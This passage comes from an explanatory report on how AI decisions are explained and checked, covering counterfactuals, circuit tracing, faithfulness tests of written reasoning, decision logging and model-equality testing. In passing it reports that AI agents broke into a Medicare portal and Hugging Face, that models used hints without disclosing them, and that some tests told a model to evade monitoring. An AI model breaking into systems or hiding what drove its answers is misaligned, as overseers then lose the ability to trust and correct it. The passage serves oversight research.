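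Suppose the lender in the credit example approves anyone at 0.50 or above, so the applicant at 0.45 needs another 0.05. Near her current figures, each extra €1,000 of income adds 0.01 and each €1,000 less debt adds 0.0125, so she would pass with €5,000 more income or €4,000 less debt. Which change is "smallest" depends on how the software measures distance. The debt change is smaller in euros, but if the typical deviation is €10,000 for income and €5,000 for debts, the income change is smaller relative to that deviation (0.5 against 0.8).

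| Distance | Closest change that gets her approved |
|---|---|
| Total euros changed | €4,000 less debt |
| Each change divided by its typical deviation, then added up | €5,000 more income (distance 0.5, against 0.8 for debt) |
| Sum of squared changes in euros | About €1,950 more income and €2,440 less debt |

All three explanations are correct. Each describes one change, though not the only one, that would have led the model to approve her if everything else had stayed the same. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several such explanations, since different people can make different changes, such as paying off a debt or finding better-paid work.

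The counterfactuals are also consistent with the Shapley values, although they may seem to conflict. Income had a share of +0.125 when the lender compared her with all applicants, so it helped her, yet the counterfactual in the second row of the table calls for a higher income. Both can be true because the Shapley value is based on how her income compares with other applicants', and the counterfactual is based on how earning more would change her own result.

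Counterfactuals can also expose discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For Black students with below-average predictions, the smallest change to the inputs that produced an average prediction included changing their race to white, which showed that the network used race. Race may still have affected a decision even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because each counterfactual reveals only some of the inputs that mattered. The search for counterfactuals also needs limits. In this experiment, it returned meaningless values for race, such as 0.3, until the researchers restricted it to real categories.

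A counterfactual has its own weaknesses as advice. The method changes one input and holds the others fixed, but in real life changing one may change another. To earn €5,000 more, the applicant may have to change jobs, and a model that also counts years with the same employer might then reject her for that. Rudin adds that the smallest change differs from person to person, and the software has no information about which changes are easy for each person. The lender also doesn't promise to use the same model next year.

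### Written reasoning, logs and internal activity

None of these methods works well for an agent that reads a long file, searches the web and writes a report. Its input may be thousands of words long, and listing how much each word contributed to the output wouldn't explain much. Explanations of systems built on language models can draw on other material.

The easiest explanation to obtain is the reasoning that many models write before they answer. An agent assessing a loan might write that the applicant's debts exceed half her income, that the bank's policy sets a limit of 40%, and that it should therefore refuse. Anyone can read this, and may see at once that the agent misread the policy. However, the model produces this reasoning in the same way as its answer, by predicting one piece of text after another, so the reasoning could leave out something that influenced the decision.

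An agent's log is a record of its actions, such as the files it opened, the commands it ran and the replies it received. Ordinary software around the model can write the log, so the log's accuracy doesn't have to depend on the model's own account. In the Medicare case, a log could show when the agent switched from public statistics to running commands on the server. It couldn't show why, although the agent's written reasoning from the same moment might help explain it. Logging one agent's actions is easy, but someone has to find the relevant lines, and OpenAI had to search billions of runs.

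Interpretability research tries to find the causes inside the model. One leading method, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, works in steps:

1. Researchers train a substitute for part of the network. It imitates that part's outputs but works with "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or capital cities.
2. They run a prompt through the model with the substitute in place and record which features become active.
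3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones and to the next word. A feature with activity 3 and an influence of 0.2 on another contributes 0.6 to it.
4. They draw the contributions as a graph from prompt to output, and combine related features into labelled groups.
5. They suppress or strengthen a group in the model to see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Such a graph can show whether the model worked out "Texas" on its way to "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A review on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, covers ten investigations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Graphs and interventions together uncovered mechanisms for multi-step reasoning, planning ahead and holding back invented answers, so the method has worked on a commercial model, not just on toy ones. But Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit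 tracing tools* (2025) cautions that the graphs reveal the steps only partially. The first version of the method didn't explain attention, the mechanism that moves information between words. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added a way to do so.

Labelling the groups by hand used to be the slowest step, but language models can now do much of it. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model descriptions of the features and had it sort them. On questions about capitals like the one above, it found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. They then used it to label 1,000 graphs and had another model pick out the ones worth a researcher's time. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also automated the descriptions. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, they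 found groups of features responsible for harmful advice that a user had tricked the model into giving. Automation saves labour, but the explanation then also depends on whether the language model labelled the groups correctly.

Computing power and access still limit tracing. *CodeCircuit* (2026) traced a model with two billion parameters on a single graphics processor, kept at most 8,192 features per graph and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, or about 90 words. Each graph also explains only the choice of the next piece of text, so a report of 2,000 pieces could require 2,000 graphs. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) saves effort by tracing only selected words in written reasoning. Tracing also requires the model's internals, so outsiders can use the public tools on open models but need the developer's help with proprietary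 ones. For now, the method is better suited to investigating one suspicious output than to explaining every loan refusal.

### Matching the explanation to its recipient

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York lists four purposes of an explanation: to justify a decision, correct an error, improve a system, and discover what the system has learned. A person refused a loan mostly cares about the justification, while developers need the other three.

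| Method | What it needs | Whom it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model | A problem that a simple model can handle | Regulators, who can examine the whole rule before anyone uses it, and deployers who must weigh facts the model ignores |
| Feature attribution | Many runs of the model and a comparison group | Developers and deployers looking for unusual cases or suspicious inputs |
| Counterfactual | A search through altered records and a measure of distance | Affected people who want to contest a decision or try again |
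| Written reasoning | Only the model's text | Deployers supervising an agent at work |
| Log of actions | Recording software that is running before anything goes wrong | Accident investigators |
| Internal tracing | The model's internals, computing power and experts | Developers, and auditors with white-box access |

A lender may need several of these explanations for one decision. It could send the applicant two counterfactuals, give its staff the attribution, and keep the log in case a regulator asks for it.

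A buyer or regulator that wants such explanations has to specify them in terms an inspector can check. IEEE 7001, a standard that the engineering association IEEE (2022) published in March 2022, offers one way to do this. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which distinguishes five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A system gets a level from 0 to 5 for each group, and an inspector only has to check whether the system has the feature that a level requires. The draft levels for robots are given below, in shortened form, for two of the groups.

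| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that describes how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in an established format that also records high-level decisions |
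| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Each level for investigators includes the ones below it, but a designer may choose level 2 for users without level 1. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a fictional hospital cleaning robot. Its maker aims for level 3 for investigators and goes no further, on the grounds that the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. The maker of an AI agent with access to government servers would have a much weaker justification for stopping at level 3.

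A system can comply with the standard by reaching only level 1 for a single group, so a claim of compliance means little on its own. A buyer should name the groups and levels in the contract, for instance level 3 for users and level 4 for investigators. An inspector could then stage an incident and check whether the log records the time, the decision and the reason for it.

In 2021, levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model can now answer both questions fluently about almost anything, so a developer can easily add a function that passes the inspection. The draft also defines transparency as information that is honest and relevant to the causes of an action, and an inspector can't verify honesty or relevance by checking that the robot answers.

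## Testing whether an explanation is true

Even a true explanation may not help the person who receives it. Suppose the phone company tells the customer it refused that it would have accepted her if she had moved house once instead of twice. This explanation is false if the model does not use house moves. If it is true, she may still misunderstand it and think that not moving for a year will be enough, when the model counts moves over three years. Or she may understand it but be unable to use it, because she has already moved twice and the company does not hear appeals.

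### Faithful, understood and useful

| Question | Test | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the explanation faithful to the model? | Change the factor it cites, run the model again and see whether the output moves | Whether other factors mattered too |
| Does the reader understand it? | Ask the reader to predict the model's decision in a similar case | Whether the explanation is true |
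| Does it help anyone contest or correct a decision? | Give it to half of a group and compare how many wrong decisions each half catches | Whether it would help people in a different position |

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. A counterfactual explanation passes only if making the stated change alters the decision exactly as the company said it would. That test is too strict for a list of reasons. Suppose the company refuses anyone who has moved more than once or has an unpaid bill, and both apply to a customer. Her moves are a real reason for the refusal, but changing them alone would not reverse it, because the unpaid bill is enough. An examiner has to remove both reasons and then restore them one at a time. The examiner also has to change facts that the explanation didn't mention, to find out whether the company left out a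 reason.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw a simple, fully visible model were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes. If the study had tested only comprehension, the model would have looked like a success. An employer who wants recruiters to catch a hiring tool's errors should therefore measure how many they catch with and without the explanation.

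### Methods that disagree about the same decision

Experts have trouble with explanations too. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who use feature attribution. Twenty-two of them almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one method and weighed against it according to another.

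The researchers then measured the disagreement among six methods on four datasets. One simple measure is the share of the most important inputs that two methods have in common. For the Florida defendants whom the COMPAS program had scored, the researchers had seven facts per person and compared each method's top five. This comparison is lenient, because any two lists of five from the same seven facts share at least three entries, and random lists would share 71% on average. Comparing the order of the inputs is more informative. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were roughly reversed for some defendants.

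The disagreement was worse for news articles, where each word is an input. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words appeared in the same position on both lists. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both divided a picture into the same patches, but methods that scored every pixel barely agreed.

Krishna's group also showed about 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. In 68% of responses, the participant thought the two mostly or completely disagreed, though that figure reflects the examples, which the researchers had picked to show various levels of agreement. More worryingly, in 86% of responses, participants dealt with disagreement by relying on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. The participants knew the methods and could see both results side by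 side. A rejected applicant normally sees one explanation and has no idea that another method would have produced a different one.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. LIME and SHAP, for example, measure somewhat different things, because only SHAP compares the person with a reference group. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. Data scientists would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both miss the factor that mattered.

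How much this freedom matters depends on who is explaining and why. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. An engineer fixing her own model wants the most informative explanation and can try several methods. A bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue wants an explanation the customer can't contest, and it can choose the method, the method's settings, the reference group and even the model.

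Bordt and colleagues show how much explanations can vary with these choices. On a diabetes dataset, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each. On a standard German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, a typical opaque model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another model that had made the same decision.

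Researchers trained one model to recognise breast cancer and another on the same records with the diagnoses shuffled at random. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, although the second model had learned nothing about cancer. A plausible explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model is any good. Research has also shown that a provider can deliberately make such methods produce misleading explanations.

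Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model's decision has no single true reason, so nobody can prove that one reasonable attribution is more correct than another. They advise an examiner who can query the model to ignore the company's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing how the model treats men and women.

This is good advice for an examiner looking for discrimination, but it helps the individual less because she needs to know what to contest in her own case. It also applies less to counterfactuals than to attributions. Someone can check whether one fewer house move would have changed the result, even if the company could have chosen many other true statements. The law could narrow that choice by fixing the method in advance or requiring several counterfactuals, but someone would still have to check them.

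### What an outsider can and cannot check

The customer can't check the explanation herself. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare her with a man turned away from a nightclub. The bouncer refuses people because of their skin colour but tells the man that the club doesn't admit white shoes. The man is wearing white shoes, so the explanation fits what he can see, and he has no way of knowing that his shoes weren't the reason.

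The proof rests on mild assumptions. The person can confirm that the explanation matches her own record and the decision she received, but she can't see inside the model and has no reason to trust the company. For any single decision, there is always some innocent rule that would have produced it. The company can present that rule instead of the one it used, and she can't detect the substitution, however carefully she checks.

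Two decisions can be enough to expose the lie. If the man sees the bouncer admit someone who also wears white shoes and is like him in every other permitted respect, the shoes can't have been the reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they are identical in every fact the company may use but get different decisions. They prove that a company hiding a forbidden factor always leaves at least one such pair, though finding it may take a long search.

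To see how long, they trained neural networks on the German loan data and treated four facts as forbidden: employment, age, being a foreigner, and a combined field for sex and marital status. They replaced these facts with other applicants' values and checked whether the predicted risk changed. It changed in 4.25% of cases when they replaced all four, and in 0.27% when they replaced only sex and marital status. They estimate that a tester would need 160 pairs to be 99% confident of detecting the problem in the first case, and 2,555 in the second. A simple calculation gives lower numbers, about 106 and 1,700 (0.9575^106 ≈ 0.01 and 0.9973^1,700 ≈ 0.01), but both methods require more pairs than any customer could test alone.

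To find incoherent pairs, an auditor must therefore be able to submit many applications, including invented ones that differ in a single fact. Companies often limit the number of queries to protect themselves from attacks, so the auditor needs an exemption. The auditor also needs the full list of inputs. If the model uses a fact that the company hasn't disclosed, two applicants who look identical to the auditor may differ in that fact, and the company can say so afterwards.

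In the Austrian credit case, the expert wanted the refused customer, CK, to have evidence of this kind, namely other people's scores. With only her own score, CK was in the same position as the man outside the club.

Sometimes even a large number of decisions isn't enough to test an explanation. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers explanations that give a simple rule for cases similar to the one being explained. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refuses people under 25 who have moved more than once. If 1 applicant in 100 fits that description, an auditor with 10,000 records will find about 100 of them and can count how many the lender accepted despite the rule.

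If the rule mentions 20 facts, each independently true of half of all applicants, only about one applicant in a million fits it (2^20 ≈ 1,050,000). The 10,000 records will almost certainly include nobody else the rule applies to, so nobody could tell from them whether the lender made it up.

The theorem shows that the number of records an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of all cases that the narrowest explanation covers. If the auditor has far fewer records, then for any method there is some model and set of explanations for which, at least a third of the time, the auditor will misjudge how often the explanations are wrong. With somewhat more than 1/λ records, there is a method that works.

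Explanations of complicated models tend to be narrow because a simple rule can imitate such a model only over a small region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example with d inputs in which any explanation by a weighted sum is either wrong for at least a sixth of the cases it covers or covers no more than 3^(1−d) of all cases. With 20 inputs, that is less than one case in a billion, and photographs have thousands of inputs. For tables with only a few columns, some methods produce rules broad enough to check.

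The result assumes that the auditor receives a random sample of cases, with the yes-or-no decision and explanation for each. The auditor can't choose the cases or look at the model. A group of rejected applicants who pool their letters is in this position. The analysis doesn't cover Shapley values because they don't specify which other cases they should hold for, which makes them harder to check this way. Explanations that pass the test can still mislead, for instance by citing a harmless fact that correlates with the real reason.

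Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model, possibly including its parameters and training data. A more modest option is to let the auditor invent test cases that fall inside the region an explanation covers. Their theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to random samples. This approach would work best where the auditor can tell which invented applicants are realistic. The auditor would also need assurance that the company answers the test queries with the same model it uses on customers, which cryptographic proof and secure hardware could provide.

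### Whether reasoning models mention what influenced them

The explanation to be checked for a language model is often the model's written reasoning. Many researchers take this reasoning at face value. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning treated it as a way to make a model interpretable, including 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems.

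Anthropic published the best-known test of this assumption in 2025. Its researchers gave models each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one pointing to a particular answer. They used six kinds of hint, including an expert's supposed opinion and an answer key that the model wasn't meant to see. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so a faithful explanation would mention the hint.

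The models usually didn't mention the hints they followed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this experiment Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had followed one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more honest.

Further training that rewarded correct answers made Anthropic's model mention hints somewhat more often at first, but the improvement then stopped. When training rewarded models for using hints that pointed to a wrong answer, they learned to exploit the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), other researchers later found that rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points while accuracy held steady. The studies measured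 faithfulness in different ways, so it remains unclear whether such training helps slightly or does some harm. Neither result suggests that models will explain their reasoning more faithfully just because they get better at finding the right answer.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and more than 41,000 runs. The models followed a hint 10,276 times and mentioned it in 69.7% of those cases. The rate varied by hint and by model, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a newer DeepSeek model.

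| What the hint said | Share of cases in which the reasoning mentioned it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% |

The models were more likely to mention a hint that involved breaking the rules than one that relied on social pressure. This helps someone trying to catch cheating, but it is less reassuring for a bank, where the more likely problem is a model that adopts a loan officer's opinion and then writes a justification that sounds independent.

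These rates depend on the test and on how the results are judged. Young had one language model judge whether each piece of reasoning relied on the hint, then repeated the judging with a keyword search backed by three other models. The overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, probably because Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was more generous, and the model may have changed in between. A company that reports a single faithfulness score therefore discloses very little unless it also describes the test and the judge.

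Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, which is all that many users see. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. Young interprets this as suppression, though it may partly reflect that final answers are short and leave out much of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a deployer that gives a customer only the explanation in the answer withholds the better evidence.

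Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without the artificial setup of a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that gave the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again with the rivers swapped, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't have determined the answer. Models trained to reason at length contradicted themselves in this way less often than other models, but still did so.

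### Whether an explanation helps predict the next answer

Hint tests are also becoming less useful, because they check whether a model mentions a hint it followed, and newer models follow hints less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this a vanishing signal and propose a test that doesn't depend on fooling the model. They argue that reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at predicting what the model will do in a similar case.

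In one of their examples, a model assesses a patient for heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will say about a patient who differs in one or two facts, such as age. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of avoidable errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

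If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. A gain of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled the reader.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with gains between 11% and 37%. They helped slightly more than explanations a different model wrote for the same answer, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation of its own answer contains some information that another model couldn't have guessed from the question and answer.

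Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue straight, explaining that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. With the sexes reversed, it swerved into the men. The stated principle can't have decided both cases, and anyone who relied on it would have predicted the second one wrongly.

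Explanations helped least with these moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, and most with diabetes, with 43%. Education and occupation were especially likely to be behind misleading explanations of income predictions, while sex, race and age were not. This suggests that the misleading explanations came more from difficulty describing complicated reasoning than from concealing a bias. However, the experiment gave the models no obvious incentive to hide anything, and its averages don't guarantee that any particular explanation is true.

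Evidence is mixed on whether larger models give better explanations. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), researchers asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, then ran the edited version. The share of edits that worked rose 12 points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues found that size helped among small models but made no clear difference among the leading commercial ones. Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and whether it mentioned hints. Saying what would change an answer may be a different skill from reporting what influenced it.

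### Where the testing of written reasoning stands

In November 2026, Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish about their models' reasoning. They distinguish three ways in which it can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

- The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification. Hint tests can detect this.
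- The model needs to write something in order to work out the answer, but the words don't describe the work. Researchers can delete or alter steps and see whether the answer changes as it should.
- The exact wording carries information that a human reader can't see. Researchers can rephrase the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning and see whether the model does worse.

None of the three developers publishes results for the full set. Anthropic reports scores for unfaithful reasoning and finds that its more powerful models do better, though the problem persists. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less faithful than an earlier model in some situations and that its reasoning was substantially harder to monitor. OpenAI says its concerns rest largely on tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. Google DeepMind doesn't systematically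 report faithfulness in its safety reports. The companies use different tests, so nobody can rank their models from these figures. Outsiders mostly can't repeat the tests because they don't have the raw reasoning.

### When incomplete reasoning is still good evidence

An incomplete explanation can still be useful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that some explanations classed as unfaithful in hint tests are only incomplete. For example, a model may write down a calculation it really used but omit that a hint also influenced it. An auditor who reads that explanation learns something true, but not everything she needs.

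METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that requiring a model to report every influence in every situation sets a very high bar, which someone watching for dangerous behaviour may not need. It suggests treating the written reasoning as a scratchpad that the model uses to remember and plan, rather than as the model's account of itself. A person who multiplies two long numbers on paper may not write down why she wanted the answer, but her working will show the multiplication, because she couldn't have done it in her head.

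On this view, the reasoning is most reliable when the task is too hard for the model to do without it. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with hints of varying difficulty. Models often used a hint without mentioning it if it stated the answer outright. When extracting the answer took several steps, they rarely managed to use the hint without writing out those steps in their reasoning. Later tests on models from other companies showed the same pattern.

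Written reasoning is better evidence about an agent's long operation than about a quick decision. An agent that breaks into a server has to try commands, read the results and revise its plan, and it will probably write much of this down. OpenAI has said that software monitoring its agents' reasoning would probably have caught the agents' attack on Hugging Face, had it been running. A capable model can rank a CV or refuse a small loan with hardly any written reasoning, so a forbidden influence, such as an applicant's foreign-sounding name, could affect the result without leaving a trace. For such decisions, an examiner should change the name and run the model again.

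Which tasks are hard also changes as models improve. Davies and Bearman report that GPT-6 Astra can complete many more tasks than its predecessors without writing any reasoning. An auditor who relies on written reasoning therefore has to confirm that each new model still needs it for the task. One way is to make the model answer immediately and see whether it fails. Davies and Bearman also want qualified outsiders to see the raw reasoning and enough of the model's design to check whether it can reason in some other way.

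## Tying an explanation to the system that is running

To test an explanation by changing a name in the input and running the model again, an examiner needs the original input and the version of the model that received it. Suppose a bank refuses a loan in March and replaces its model in June. Testing the new model in September would not show why the loan was refused. The bank needs to have kept a record of the decision, and outsiders need a way to check that the model they are examining is the one in the record.

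### What to record

For an AI agent that assesses loan applications, a usable record would contain at least the following, with the time of each event.

| Item | Example | What an examiner can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The application form and the bank statements the agent read | Repeat the decision |
| Model version | A fingerprint of the model's weights | Know which model to run |
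| Settings | The bank's instructions to the model, the cut-off score and the amount of randomness | Separate the model's contribution from the bank's |
| Tool calls | A query to a credit agency, and the reply | Find out whether a wrong fact came from outside |
| Output | The score, the written reasoning and the decision | Compare the explanation with what the system produced |
| Human interventions | The loan officer who overruled the score | Establish who made the decision |

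A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string calculated from a file. Changing one weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same fingerprint. The bank also has to keep the weights, because it can't rebuild a model from its fingerprint.

Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late unless records are made as events happen. A bank that writes up a refusal after the customer complains already knows what the dispute is about and could tailor its account. If the bank instead sends a regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, the regulator can later detect any change to the log without learning anything about customers.

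From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and supervise its use. The Act specifies what the log must include only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

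Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Legal disputes can last much longer. CK, the Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract, won her first ruling in October 2019, and courts were still deciding in February 2025 what the credit agency had to tell her. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an examiner may be able to study a system's design after the logs of what it did have been deleted.

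Vehicles have more specific rules. An event data recorder stores speed, braking and similar readings from the seconds around a crash. The EU has required one in every new car since July 2024, while American law only regulates the recorders that carmakers choose to install. Recorders traditionally covered the last five seconds before a crash, but an American rule adopted in December 2024 extends this to 20. At 62 miles per hour, a car travels about 140 metres in five seconds and 550 metres in 20.

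Speed and braking data don't show whether a person or a computer was driving. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that steer themselves within a motorway lane, therefore requires a separate recorder for automated driving. It records when the system switched on or off, signalled the driver to take over, started an emergency manoeuvre or failed severely. It must have room for 2,500 entries, and an investigator must be able to identify the software version running at the time of each one. But it doesn't have to store the camera pictures, so its data can show who was driving but may not be enough to explain why the software missed a pedestrian.

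### Two crashes in which the company held the record

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour while he bent down to look for his phone. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to Claims Journal (2026), the car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

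In the lawsuit that followed, Tesla said it did not have key data from the car's Autopilot computer, but a specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's hardware. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent the data to Tesla shortly after the crash, and that Tesla found its own copy after the specialist showed the data existed. Tesla denied hiding it deliberately. Hoodline's *miami judge tells tesla to pay up in 243 million autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's lawyers have challenged how the plaintiffs extracted the data.

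In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists the award as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, and observers expected Tesla to appeal. Nobody can say how much the recovered data influenced the jury, but the plaintiffs obtained it only because the car's computer had survived and they could pay someone with rare skills to read it.

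On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). The car's records, which Cruise had from the start, showed that it pulled over because its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact.

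Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day. According to a review by a law firm Cruise hired, the staff played the full video but didn't mention the dragging aloud, and a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it. The company's first written reports to the federal safety agency NHTSA also left out the dragging. On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

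| Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty in 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty in 2024 and closer supervision |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine in 2024, after Cruise admitted filing a false report |

The fines total about $2.1 million, which is trivial for General Motors. The suspension was much more expensive. Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

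In both disputes, the company being judged controlled the record and decided what to hand over, as OpenAI did after its agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. Better recorders would not have prevented either dispute. A regulator can rely less on the company by requiring the raw records, or by requiring companies to deposit a fingerprint of them immediately after a crash, so that a company can't later deny having the records.

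### Agents that work across several firms

The records needed to explain an agent's action may be split among several companies. Suppose a clinic's purchasing agent orders 1,000 boxes of gloves instead of 100. The clinic rents the agent from a software firm, which rents the model from a developer, and the order goes to a supplier's sales agent. The clinic has the original instruction, the software firm has the tool calls, the developer may have the written reasoning, and the supplier has the messages between the two agents. Nobody can tell from one of these logs alone whether the clinic's agent misread the instruction or accepted a bulk discount that the supplier's agent offered.

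To combine the logs, investigators need a task identifier that is sent with every request. They also need an identifier for each agent that leads to the firm responsible for it and the version that was running. Since anyone can copy an identifier, the agent's operator has to sign it with a secret key. An agent that breaks into a server may omit its identifier, so identifiers help with break-ins only if servers refuse requests that lack them. The firms may also be unwilling to show each other their logs, but they could exchange fingerprints of their log entries during the task and reveal the matching entries only to an investigator.

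In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met near San Francisco's annual IEEE security conference to discuss this kind of evidence. The summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), describes a session on logging a model's inputs and outputs securely and completely, so that a checker can later rerun a random sample. If a provider had secretly used another model for 1% of requests, a random sample of 300 requests would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the substituted ones (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95).

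Rerunning is difficult because a model can give different answers to the same question. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the rounding and occasionally changes the next word. Roy Rinberg, then presenting as a Harvard researcher, showed the workshop a prototype that handles this variation. For agents, the log must also contain every reply from outside systems, because a supplier's website, for example, may have changed since the agent visited it.

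### Testing which model a service runs

Rerunning requests to check whether a model has changed requires a copy of the model, and most customers have only the replies. A provider can save money by quietly switching to a cheaper model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for such changes. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy, and collects several replies from each. The test then counts how many positions in each pair of replies contain the same token, which is a word or part of a word. "The bank is open" and "the bank was open" match in three positions out of four. The difference between the two sources is

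D = average matches within sample 1 + average matches within sample 2 − 2 × average matches between the samples.

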